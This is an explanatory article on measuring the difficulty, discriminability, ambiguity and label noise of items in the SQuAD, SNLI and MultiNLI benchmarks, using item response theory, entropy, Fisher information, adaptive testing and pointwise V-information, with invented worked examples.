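# Difficulty, ambiguity, noise and discriminability of test items in question-answering and natural-language-inference benchmarks

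## The benchmarks and the four properties of a test item

In natural language processing, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers that researchers use to score and compare models. The score is usually an average in which every item counts equally. However, items differ in how hard they are (difficulty), how well they separate strong models from weak ones (discriminability), how uncertain models or readers are about the answer (ambiguity), and how reliable the recorded answer is (label noise).

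Much of the work on these four properties uses two families of English-language benchmarks. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and the later, more varied MultiNLI test whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence. An item is one test example with its answer key, either a question and its passage with the correct answer, or a pair of sentences with the label that relates them.

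### Finding an answer in a passage

In SQuAD a model receives a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it, and has to pick out the stretch of text (the span) that answers the question. An invented item of this type could use the following passage:

The town's first lighthouse opened in 1874. Storms in the winter of 1891 cracked its tower, and the council replaced it with a steel one two years later.

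The question is "What cracked the tower of the first lighthouse?" and the answer is "Storms in the winter of 1891".

To build the dataset introduced in *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph. Workers typed the questions in their own words, with copying and pasting disabled, and highlighted each answer in the text. The team split the resulting 107,785 question-answer pairs into a training set for models to learn from, a development set for researchers to check their progress, and a test set for the official score. The test set is secret, as Stanford's course handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022) explains, so anyone studying single items usually uses the development set.

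Each development and test question has at least three answers, because the team asked more workers to mark the shortest span that answered it. All of these spans count as gold answers, meaning answers scored as correct, and no vote is taken to choose among them.

Two scores compare a model's span with the gold answers. Exact match gives 1 if the span is identical to any gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens). It combines precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the model's:

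F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that two annotators highlighted "Storms in the winter of 1891", a third highlighted only "Storms", and a model answers "Storms in the winter". The official scoring script, a copy of which is hosted by Hugging Face, first lower-cases the answers and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The longer gold answer then has five words, including all three in the model's answer. Precision is 1, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.75. Against the shorter gold answer, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The script keeps the higher score on each metric, so the model scores 0.75 on this item under F1 and 0 under exact match. The dataset score is the average over all questions.

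This first version, SQuAD 1.1, guarantees that every passage contains an answer, so a model can do well by choosing the span that looks most related to the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer and released the result as SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones. Each had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For the lighthouse passage, "What cracked the steel tower?" would meet these requirements. The storms are a plausible answer, but they hit the older tower. The SQuAD 2.0 development set has 11,873 items, of which 5,945 are unanswerable. On those, a model scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else, under both exact match and F1.

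### Judging what follows from a sentence

An item in SNLI or MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, that the model must label as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Take the invented premise "Two children are building a sandcastle on the beach." The hypothesis "There are children outdoors" must be true if the premise is (entailment). "The children are brother and sister" may or may not be true (neutral). "The children are asleep in bed" cannot be true of the same scene (contradiction). The task is usually called natural language inference, though some authors use that name more broadly. In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) apply it to any conclusion that goes beyond what a text expresses, and call the sentence-pair task textual entailment.

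Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI from photo captions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. A crowdworker saw a caption, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Every pair came with a label from its writer, and the three labels were equally common. The correct label can depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same event; otherwise the pair is neutral. Asking for captions of a single photo encouraged writers to assume the same event, although Bowman and colleagues grant that it did not remove the problem entirely.

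The corpus has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, including all 10,000 development and 10,000 test items, four more workers each chose a label, giving each item five labels including the sentence writer's. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, even if it differed from the writer's. Items on which no label reached three votes stay in the published files, but researchers leave them out of the evaluation.

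MultiNLI follows the same procedure with more varied text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres, among them telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and collected 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The evaluation items come in a "matched" set, drawn from those five, and a "mismatched" set, drawn from the other five, with 10,000 development items in each. The votes came out almost the same in the two corpora:

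| Share of relabelled pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Gold label is the author's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from the author's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The score for both is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label equals the gold label. About two pairs in five have a gold label and at least one dissenting vote, and these count the same toward accuracy as unanimous pairs. Researchers still use both corpora. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them, again without the items that lack a gold label.

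### Answer probabilities and entropy

Accuracy and exact match record only whether a model was right, but several measures of item properties need the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. Most of them obtain it by fine-tuning. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the standard method in *BERT*. They first trained a neural network to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. They then added one small output layer for the task at hand and trained the whole network further on labelled examples, such as the SQuAD or MultiNLI training set. This second stage, called fine-tuning, takes only two or three passes (epochs) through the SQuAD training data, depending on the version. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy of the network.

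For each sentence pair, the output layer computes one number for each of the three labels, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. A model might give entailment 0.7, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0.1. If the gold label is neutral, the model is wrong, with a probability of only 0.2 on the gold label. A model that gave entailment 0.5 and neutral 0.45 would also be wrong, and the error would lower accuracy by the same amount, but it would be much closer to choosing the gold label.

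When the answer is a span, the calculation takes one more step, because the possible answers are stretches of text in the passage. BERT gives every word a probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, multiply the gold span's start and end probabilities, then divide by the sum of these products over all valid pairs of start and end. If the correct first word has probability 0.8, the correct last word has 0.9, and the products for all valid pairs sum to 0.96, the gold answer has probability 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. For SQuAD 2.0, the candidates also include "no answer", which Devlin and colleagues represent as a span that starts and ends at a special marker in front of the text.

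A set of probabilities can be concentrated on one answer or spread over several, and entropy expresses the spread as one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and an answer with probability 0 adds nothing. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. With three labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, when each has a third. If five annotators all choose entailment, the entropy is 0. If three choose entailment and two choose neutral, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If three choose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction, the entropy is 1.37 bits. The gold label is entailment in all three cases.

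The formula also applies to a model's output. If a model gives the labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is again 1.37 bits, but it now measures one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among five annotators.

### The response matrix

Other measures need only right and wrong answers, but from many models. These fit naturally in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. For SQuAD, exact match determines whether an answer is correct. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, used the answers of 161 models to the 11,873 development items of SQuAD 2.0, about 1.9 million entries. A more recent source of such data is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of item-by-item results from many evaluations.

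An invented matrix with four models and six items is enough to show what an average hides:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but item 1 is the only one that both answer correctly. A would score higher on a test with more items like 2 and 3, and B would score higher on a test with more items like 4 and 5.

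All four models pass item 1 and all four fail item 6, so neither item helps to rank them. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) makes the same point about language benchmarks in general. Item 4 is more useful because the best model passes it and the weakest fails it. Item 5 shows the opposite pattern, since model D answers it correctly and model C does not. With only four models this could easily be chance, but the same pattern across a hundred models would need an explanation, possibly a wrong answer key. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses a matrix of this kind to estimate the strength of the models and the properties of the items together.

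### The four properties

Some of the evidence about an item comes from models and some from the people who labelled it:

| Property | Question it answers | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | How hard is it to give the gold answer? | Models: which of them succeed, or how much the item's text helps a model to predict the gold label |
| Discriminability | How sharply does the chance of a correct answer rise as models get stronger? | Models: the answers of many models of different strength |
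| Ambiguity, model sense | How much does a model's probability for the gold label fluctuate over training? | Models: one model, measured repeatedly while it trains |
| Ambiguity, human sense | Does the item have more than one defensible reading or answer? | Annotators: their labels, and their reasons where someone collected them |
| Label noise | How unreliable is the gold label? | Annotators: how often they disagree, or what a second check of their labels turns up |

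Ambiguity has two rows because the word has two senses in this literature. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) applied it to items on which a model's predictions fluctuate during training. Kovatchev and Lease adopted that sense but warned that such items need not be ambiguous to a person. In everyday use, and in most work on annotation, an item is ambiguous if careful readers can understand it in different ways.

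Human ambiguity must also be distinguished from label noise, which is hard when the only evidence is a split vote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, use annotators' reasons to distinguish them. Different labels given for valid reasons are human label variation, while a label given for an invalid reason is an annotation error. Many measures of noise cannot make that distinction. Kovatchev and Lease, for instance, start from one minus the agreement among annotators, which is 0.4 for a MultiNLI item with a three-to-two vote, whether the two dissenters misread the sentence or saw a second meaning in it.

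## Estimating difficulty and discriminability from many models' answers

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, or the share of zeros in its column of the response matrix. This share depends heavily on which models are tested. For example, 70% of weak models may fail an item that only 10% of strong models fail. The share also doesn't show which models failed. In the invented matrix, half the models fail item 4 and half fail item 5, although item 4 favours the best model and item 5 favours the weakest. Item response theory (IRT) uses the pattern of answers as well as the totals.

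### From one parameter to four

IRT gives each respondent, whether a person or a model, a single number for ability, θ. Each item has a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the curve depends only on the item's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) is *e* to the power x. The chance of a correct answer is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 0.88 when it is two units above. All items have the same S-shaped curve, shifted left or right along the ability scale.

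If every model answers every item, this version still gives two items the same b when they have the same number of correct answers, regardless of which models gave them. Unlike the failure share, it puts difficulty and ability on a common scale, which also allows comparisons when some models have skipped some items.

The two-parameter version (2PL) adds discriminability, a, which sets how steep the curve is:

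P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Take a strong respondent at θ = 1, a weak one at θ = −1, and three items that all have b = 0:

| Item | a | Chance for θ = 1 | Chance for θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two chances average 0.5 in every row, so all three items have the same expected share of failures. Yet the sharp item nearly always separates the two respondents, the blunt one often fails to, and the reversed one favours the weaker respondent. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated a = 8.01 for a real sharp item, the SQuAD 2.0 question "Who did the Normans team up with in Anatolia?" The passage mentions both Turkish forces, the gold answer, and an Armenian state, which some systems chose. Some items have negative values of a, often because the answer key is wrong.

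Both versions assume that a weak enough respondent is always wrong and a strong enough one is always right. The three-parameter version drops the first assumption. It adds a floor, c, for the chance of success by guessing, which is 1/3 for someone who picks one of the three inference labels at random. The four-parameter version also adds a ceiling, d:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

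The curve now rises from c to d. It is steepest at ability b, where it is halfway between the two. If the sharp item's ceiling d falls from 1 to 0.6 and its floor c stays at 0, no respondent, however able, has more than a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. The strong respondent's chance drops from 0.88 to 0.53 and the weak one's from 0.12 to 0.07.

Rodriguez and colleagues call the ceiling "feasibility" and meant it to capture questions that nobody can reliably get right under the benchmark's scoring. In their fit to SQuAD 2.0, about 5% of questions had a ceiling below 0.43, and about 90% had one above 0.93. They fixed the floor at 0. This is reasonable when a model has to find the answer in the passage, but less so for the unanswerable half of the data, where a very weak model can score by declining every question.

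### Fisher information

Some answers narrow down a respondent's ability much more than others, and Fisher information measures by how much. Let p be the chance of a correct answer at ability θ, and p′ the slope of the curve at that point. A steep slope means that a small difference in ability changes the answers noticeably. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), and the larger it is, the more easily chance hides such a difference. The information is the squared slope divided by this variance:

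I(θ) = p′² / (p(1 − p))

For a curve with floor 0 and ceiling 1, differentiation gives p′ = ap(1 − p), and substituting this into the formula leaves

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

At θ = 0, the sharp and blunt items both have p = 0.5. The sharp item's information is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, and the blunt item's is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Information adds up across items, so sixteen blunt items provide as much as one sharp item. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 sharp items or 400 blunt ones.

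A sharp item is more informative than a blunt one only near its difficulty. A respondent at θ = 3 will almost certainly answer the sharp item correctly, so its information falls to 0.01, while the blunt item still has 0.04. A test therefore measures some models more precisely than others, even if they all answer the same questions. Lowering the ceiling to d = 0.6 also reduces the sharp item's information at θ = 0 from 1.0 to 0.43. The formula squares a, so an item with a strongly negative a counts as highly informative even if its answer key is wrong.

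Adding up information across items is valid only if the answers are independent once ability is fixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how people use AI, points out that items sharing a stimulus violate this assumption and are better treated as one unit. SQuAD has several questions on each paragraph, and a system that misreads the paragraph may miss them all. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

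### Fitting the parameters to a response matrix

Fitting starts from the likelihood, the probability of the whole observed matrix under a given set of abilities and item parameters. It is the product over all cells of P for each correct answer and 1 − P for each wrong one. For the SQuAD 2.0 matrix, with 161 systems and 11,873 items, the two-parameter version has 161 abilities and 23,746 item parameters to estimate.

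The matrix alone does not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves θ − b unchanged. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, as does reversing the sign of all three. A fit that allows negative a therefore also needs a way to determine which end of the scale represents higher ability. Researchers anchor the scale, usually by giving some reference group a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average. Without a common anchor, an a of 8 from one fit and an a of 2 from another are not comparable.

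Once the item parameters are known, the two-parameter version estimates a model's ability from a weighted score, the sum of a over the items that the model answered correctly. The score is weighted this way because the likelihood is highest where Σ a(y − p) = 0, with y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer on an item with a = 2 counts as much as four correct answers on items with a = 0.5. Difficulty does not affect the weight, so among models that answered the same items, a correct answer on a hard item counts no more than one on an easy item with the same a. Two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different a. *Position* (2025) warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences when an evaluation does not state which notion of capability it uses.

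The traditional fitting method averages the likelihood over a bell-shaped distribution of abilities, estimates the item parameters, and then estimates each respondent's ability with those parameters held fixed. It suits tests with a few dozen questions. Lalor and Rodriguez (2022), who wrote the Python library py-irt, found that a popular package that uses this method did not fit reliably beyond 1,000 items. Py-irt handled more than 100,000 items and 100 respondents in under a minute on a graphics processor.

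Their library uses Bayesian methods. A prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before the answers are seen. Combining it with the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Under one common prior, all difficulties come from a single normal distribution whose mean and spread are also estimated from the data, so the estimate for an item with little evidence ends up near the average instead of at an extreme value.

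With thousands of parameters, the exact posterior takes too much computation. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, typically a separate normal curve for each parameter, and adjusts the curves' centres and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. The widths also measure each estimate's uncertainty, although separate curves leave out correlations between parameters. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, tested this method on human answers to SNLI items. Its estimates typically differed from the traditional ones by about 0.16 for difficulty and 0.15 for ability.

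Neither method can recover discriminability when all respondents agree. If every model passes an item, any positive a fits the answers equally well once b is low enough. The answers show only that the item is easy for these models, so the reported a comes from the prior. The same problem arises when every model fails. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks for two examples of types of Turing machine, and none of the 161 systems matched the gold answer. Rodriguez and colleagues' fit gives this question a high discriminability, a = 3.24, but this value doesn't affect any prediction because the fitted ceiling is 0, which makes the item's curve flat at zero.

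Difficulty can also be undetermined when a is close to 0, because the curve is then nearly flat and has no clear steepest point. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a two-parameter version to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. In high school mathematics, a was exactly 0 for 121 of the 270 items, so b has no meaning for them. Item parameter tables are therefore best read by looking at a, b and the ceiling together.

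### From human respondents to artificial crowds

The first applications to language benchmarks used people as respondents. For *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu chose 180 SNLI pairs, 90 with a unanimous gold label and 90 whose gold label got four of five votes. After attention checks, they had 983 crowdworkers' answers to each unanimous pair and 976 to each of the others. The answers reflected three separate abilities, one for each gold label, so the team fitted entailment, neutral and contradiction items separately. They removed items with flat or badly fitting curves and refitted until no more needed removing. This left 124 pairs, 76 unanimous and 48 with split votes. None of the split-vote pairs were entailment pairs, because the team found no version of IRT that described the answers to those in an interpretable way.

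With the scale in place, they placed a neural network trained on SNLI among the crowdworkers:

| Type of pair | Network's accuracy | Network's ability (θ) | Percentile among crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, unanimous | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45 |
| Neutral, unanimous | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66 |
| Neutral, four of five | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67 |
| Contradiction, unanimous | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94 |
| Contradiction, four of five | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96 |

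The network is most accurate on unanimous entailment pairs, but its ability on them is slightly below average because people found those pairs very easy. On contradiction, its accuracy is nine points lower on split-vote pairs than on unanimous ones, while its ability is about the same. The comparison is inexact because accuracy is based on all SNLI items of each type with five labels, and ability on only the few dozen kept after selection. It still illustrates the purpose of b, which is to separate a hard test from a weak respondent.

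The difficulty values also look sensible. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2018), Lalor, Wu and colleagues list the premise "A little girl eating a sucker" with the hypothesis "A child eating candy" at b = −2.74. A harder pair, at b = 0.51, has the premise "People were watching the tournament in the stadium" and the hypothesis "The people are sitting outside on the grass". Its gold label is contradiction, although some stadiums have lawn seating. Lalor, Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on between 100 and 500,000 SNLI examples and tested them on the items with known difficulty. Items that were harder for people were harder for the networks at every training size, and performance improved faster on easy items than on hard ones as training data increased.

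Collecting a thousand human answers per item is impractical for a benchmark with 10,000 items. In the 2019 paper, Lalor and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with 1,000 small neural networks. They trained each network on a different random part of the SNLI training set and corrupted some of the labels, which produced a wide range of ability. They then fitted the one-parameter version to the networks' answers and compared the resulting difficulties with those estimated from human answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.41, and 0.50 with a more complex network.

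For comparison, they split the human respondents into two halves, and the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.99. Because the human difficulties are so stable, most of the gap between 0.5 and 1 must come from real differences between people and these networks or from noise in the networks' answers. A difficulty estimated from models is therefore only a rough guide to what people find hard. The networks also differed only in the amount and quality of their training data, so they were much more alike than the systems on a public leaderboard.

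### The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard

Rodriguez and colleagues used real submissions instead. They fitted several versions of IRT to the SQuAD 2.0 matrix with 10% of the answers hidden, and first checked whether the fitted curves could predict which hidden answers were correct. Always predicting "correct" would be right 80.4% of the time, so plain accuracy is a weak measure here. They relied mainly on the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

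By this measure, every version of IRT did better than the best logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that could also use the words of the question, the length of the passage and the topic of the article. Adding discriminability to difficulty improved the predictions, and adding the ceiling improved them further. In the logistic regression, the identity of the item improved predictions more than the identity of the system answering it. This supports the premise that the properties of items account for much of the variation in the matrix.

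In the second test, the team repeatedly drew two non-overlapping samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Rankings by IRT ability agreed with each other better than rankings by exact match did at every sample size, and the difference was largest for small samples. Among the 115 systems with results on both the development set and the secret test set, ability rankings from development samples also predicted the test-set ranking better than exact-match rankings did.

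On the full data, however, the advantage disappears. The correlation between the development and test rankings is 0.953 for exact match and 0.950 for ability. This comparison leaves out the ceiling because the version that included it overfitted. With nearly 12,000 questions, the errors of a plain average mostly cancel out. The case for ranking models with IRT is therefore strongest when evaluators can use only a few items.

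To compare ways of choosing items, Rodriguez and colleagues set aside a fifth of the systems as new, estimated the item parameters from the others, and then ranked the new systems on small sets of questions. They chose the questions either at random or by one of four criteria: highest difficulty, highest discriminability, highest sum of the two, or most Fisher information summed over the new systems. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking on the complete development set.

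With few items, three of these strategies beat random choice, but picking the hardest items did worse than random. The formula a²p(1 − p) suggests a reason. If nearly every system fails an item, p is close to 0 and so is the information. Some of the hardest items are also hard for reasons unrelated to reading. For the question "What reform was attempted following the Nice Treaty?", the official answer is a 16-word span. Only one of 161 systems matched it exactly, although the average token F1 was 0.55. The question's estimated difficulty of 2.38 reflects the length of that span.

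In this experiment, choosing items by information was not clearly better than choosing them by discriminability. The researchers suspect that early estimates of a new model's ability are too unstable, which leads the procedure to choose items of the wrong difficulty. They tried to limit this problem by starting every new model on the 25 most discriminating items.

### Adaptive selection for language models

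In that experiment all newcomers received the same questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose a separate set for each model, as computerised exams do for students. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, repeats a short loop:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
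3. Give the model this item and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

In adaptive testing, a model gets a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Difficulty affects the ability estimate in this setting because different models answer different questions.

The team fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, among them MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. They then applied the method to six other models at between 61 and 94 points during training. To separate the effect of the ability scale from that of the selection, they also estimated abilities from randomly chosen items. Lower numbers are better throughout:

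| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank error is the average number of places between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is the score's total movement between consecutive checkpoints, divided by its net change over training. With 500 items, most of the improvement in rank error comes from the ability scale, and adaptive selection adds almost nothing. Adaptive selection halves fluctuation with the same number of items, while the ability scale does not reduce it.

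Hofmann and colleagues also found that estimated ability could keep rising after accuracy had levelled off. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated without improving, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. When they stopped each test at a fixed standard error, the number of HellaSwag items another model needed rose from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway.

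The method depends on the models whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty, because there are no correct answers from which to estimate how hard each one is. A new model that is better than all 102 soon reaches these items, whose difficulties the scale does not distinguish. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the parameters with newer models.

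### Dependence on the models included

In every use of IRT, the estimated abilities and difficulties depend on the population of respondents, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out. Changing the anchor is harmless because it shifts all the numbers together, but a different population could also put the items in a different order, which is more serious. The correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between human and network difficulties on SNLI shows how large such changes can be. The published parameters for SQuAD 2.0 describe systems from 2021 or earlier, and other questions may well be hard for current language models.

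In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the standard errors of a and b fell with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving them takes four times as many models. Asking a model the same question again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add a respondent. Public leaderboards contain many variants of a few base models, and variants of the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average performance on one MMLU subject, models derived from Mistral mostly fell in a separate band. A few hundred related models may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and a large family can bias the estimated item parameters towards its own strengths.

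One way to get more out of each model is to use the probability that it gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the gold label 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as 1 in a binary matrix. Takayama and Shimizu put the probability itself, q, in the place of the 1 or 0, and choose the parameters that maximise the sum of

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

over all cells, where P is the chance from the two-parameter curve. For a binary answer this is the ordinary log-likelihood, so models that report only their final choice can take part in the same fit. In the simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 binary ones improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 further binary ones. The reverse did not work as well. A few binary respondents added to 100 with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, since the method gives the noisier answers equal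 weight.

Their MMLU data show a practical difficulty with mixing probabilities and right-or-wrong records, which measure somewhat different things even though one formula can accommodate both. They combined probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong records from another, for 6,544 model entries in total. Only 22 models appeared in both sources, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher from the right-or-wrong records than from the probabilities. Much of the gap in average scores closed when they converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong answers by taking each model's top choice. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 before this conversion and gets a perfect score after it.

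### When one ability is not enough

All the fits so far summarise a model by one number. If every a is positive, the two-parameter version implies that the model with the higher θ has the better chance of answering each item correctly. Discriminability can then widen or narrow the gap between two models, but it cannot reverse their order on any item.

A single ability summarises models' answers to MMLU items fairly well in high school psychology but leaves out a great deal in abstract algebra. Takayama and Shimizu examined how strongly the answers to different items were correlated within each subject. In psychology, one common factor accounted for 64% of the variation and was about thirteen times as large as the next factor. In algebra, it accounted for 26% and was less than twice as large as the next.

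Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied interactions between models and items using the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, one based on Phi-3-mini and one on DeepSeek-R1, answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right.

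To describe such differences, Luo and colleagues placed all the models and items as points on a two-dimensional map. In the one-parameter version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − b. They subtract the distance between the model's point and the item's point:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − distance

A model now does better on items close to it than its overall ability suggests, and worse on items far away. The fitting procedure chooses the positions from the response matrix alone, without using the items' content, but items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. This was clearest for yes-or-no questions. In one task, one model correctly answered all 122 items whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no", while another model did the reverse.

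Luo and colleagues then estimated how much such tendencies raised or lowered each model's score. When they removed this effect, the Phi-based model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek-based one rose from 344th to 97th. The median change across all models was 61 places. However, the adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test on 17 models, a similar correction for answer labels such as A and B moved the ranking further from the one those models got when scored on the text of the options instead of their letters.

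The two benchmark families with which this work began show the same kind of structure. In the human data on SNLI, the three abilities corresponded to the three gold labels. For SQuAD 2.0, Rodriguez and colleagues also fitted a version with ten dimensions of ability. They had limited success interpreting the dimensions, but one of the two clearest patterns was whether a question was answerable. A system that declines to answer too readily scores higher on the unanswerable half of the questions and lower on the answerable half, whatever its reading ability. If stronger systems decline less often than weaker ones, some unanswerable questions will get a low or even negative discriminability (*a*) although their answer keys are correct.

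## Difficulty as the information a model can use

Item response theory estimates difficulty from the answers of many models, and its estimates hold for that group of models. Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures difficulty for a single kind of model. It compares how well the model predicts an item's gold label with and without the item's text, and the item counts as harder when the text improves the prediction less.

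### Training with and without the input

V-usable information measures how much information about the label a given family of models, V, can extract from the text. The family might be all the versions of BERT-base that fine-tuning can produce. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) motivates the measure with encrypted text. An encrypted sentence still contains all its information about the label in the usual mathematical sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a language model could no longer use that information, so the task would become much harder for it.

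Computing PVI takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the training inputs and their gold labels.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input.
3. Take an item that neither copy has trained on, and record the probability that each copy gives to its gold label, y.

With p_full for the copy that sees the input and p_empty for the copy that doesn't, the formula is

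PVI = −log₂ p_empty(y) + log₂ p_full(y)

This is the same as log₂(p_full / p_empty), so one bit means that the input doubled the probability of the gold label.

The copy trained on empty strings always gets the same input, so it can learn only how common each label is. *The Gray Area* (2026), which applies PVI to Reddit moderators' decisions, skips this copy and uses the label frequencies directly. It also trains the other model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, so that every item gets a value from a model that never trained on it.

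Here are three invented cases for an inference dataset in which the labels are equally common:

| Item | What the comparison model sees | Its probability for the gold label | Full model's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1/3 | 0.9 | 1.43 |
| B | Nothing | 1/3 | 0.05 | −2.74 |
| A | The hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

Item A is easy because the text raises the probability of the gold label from 1/3 to 0.9. On item B, the text lowers it to 0.05, so the model would have done better to ignore the text. This may happen when the gold label is wrong and the model confidently predicts the correct one.

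The last row repeats item A with the same answer from the full model, but the comparison model is now given the hypothesis. The hypothesis already reveals the answer, so the premise adds just 0.17 bits. Whether item A counts as easy or hard thus depends on which input the comparison model lacks. The two sentences together provide a lot of usable information, but the item is little use for testing whether a model relates one to the other.

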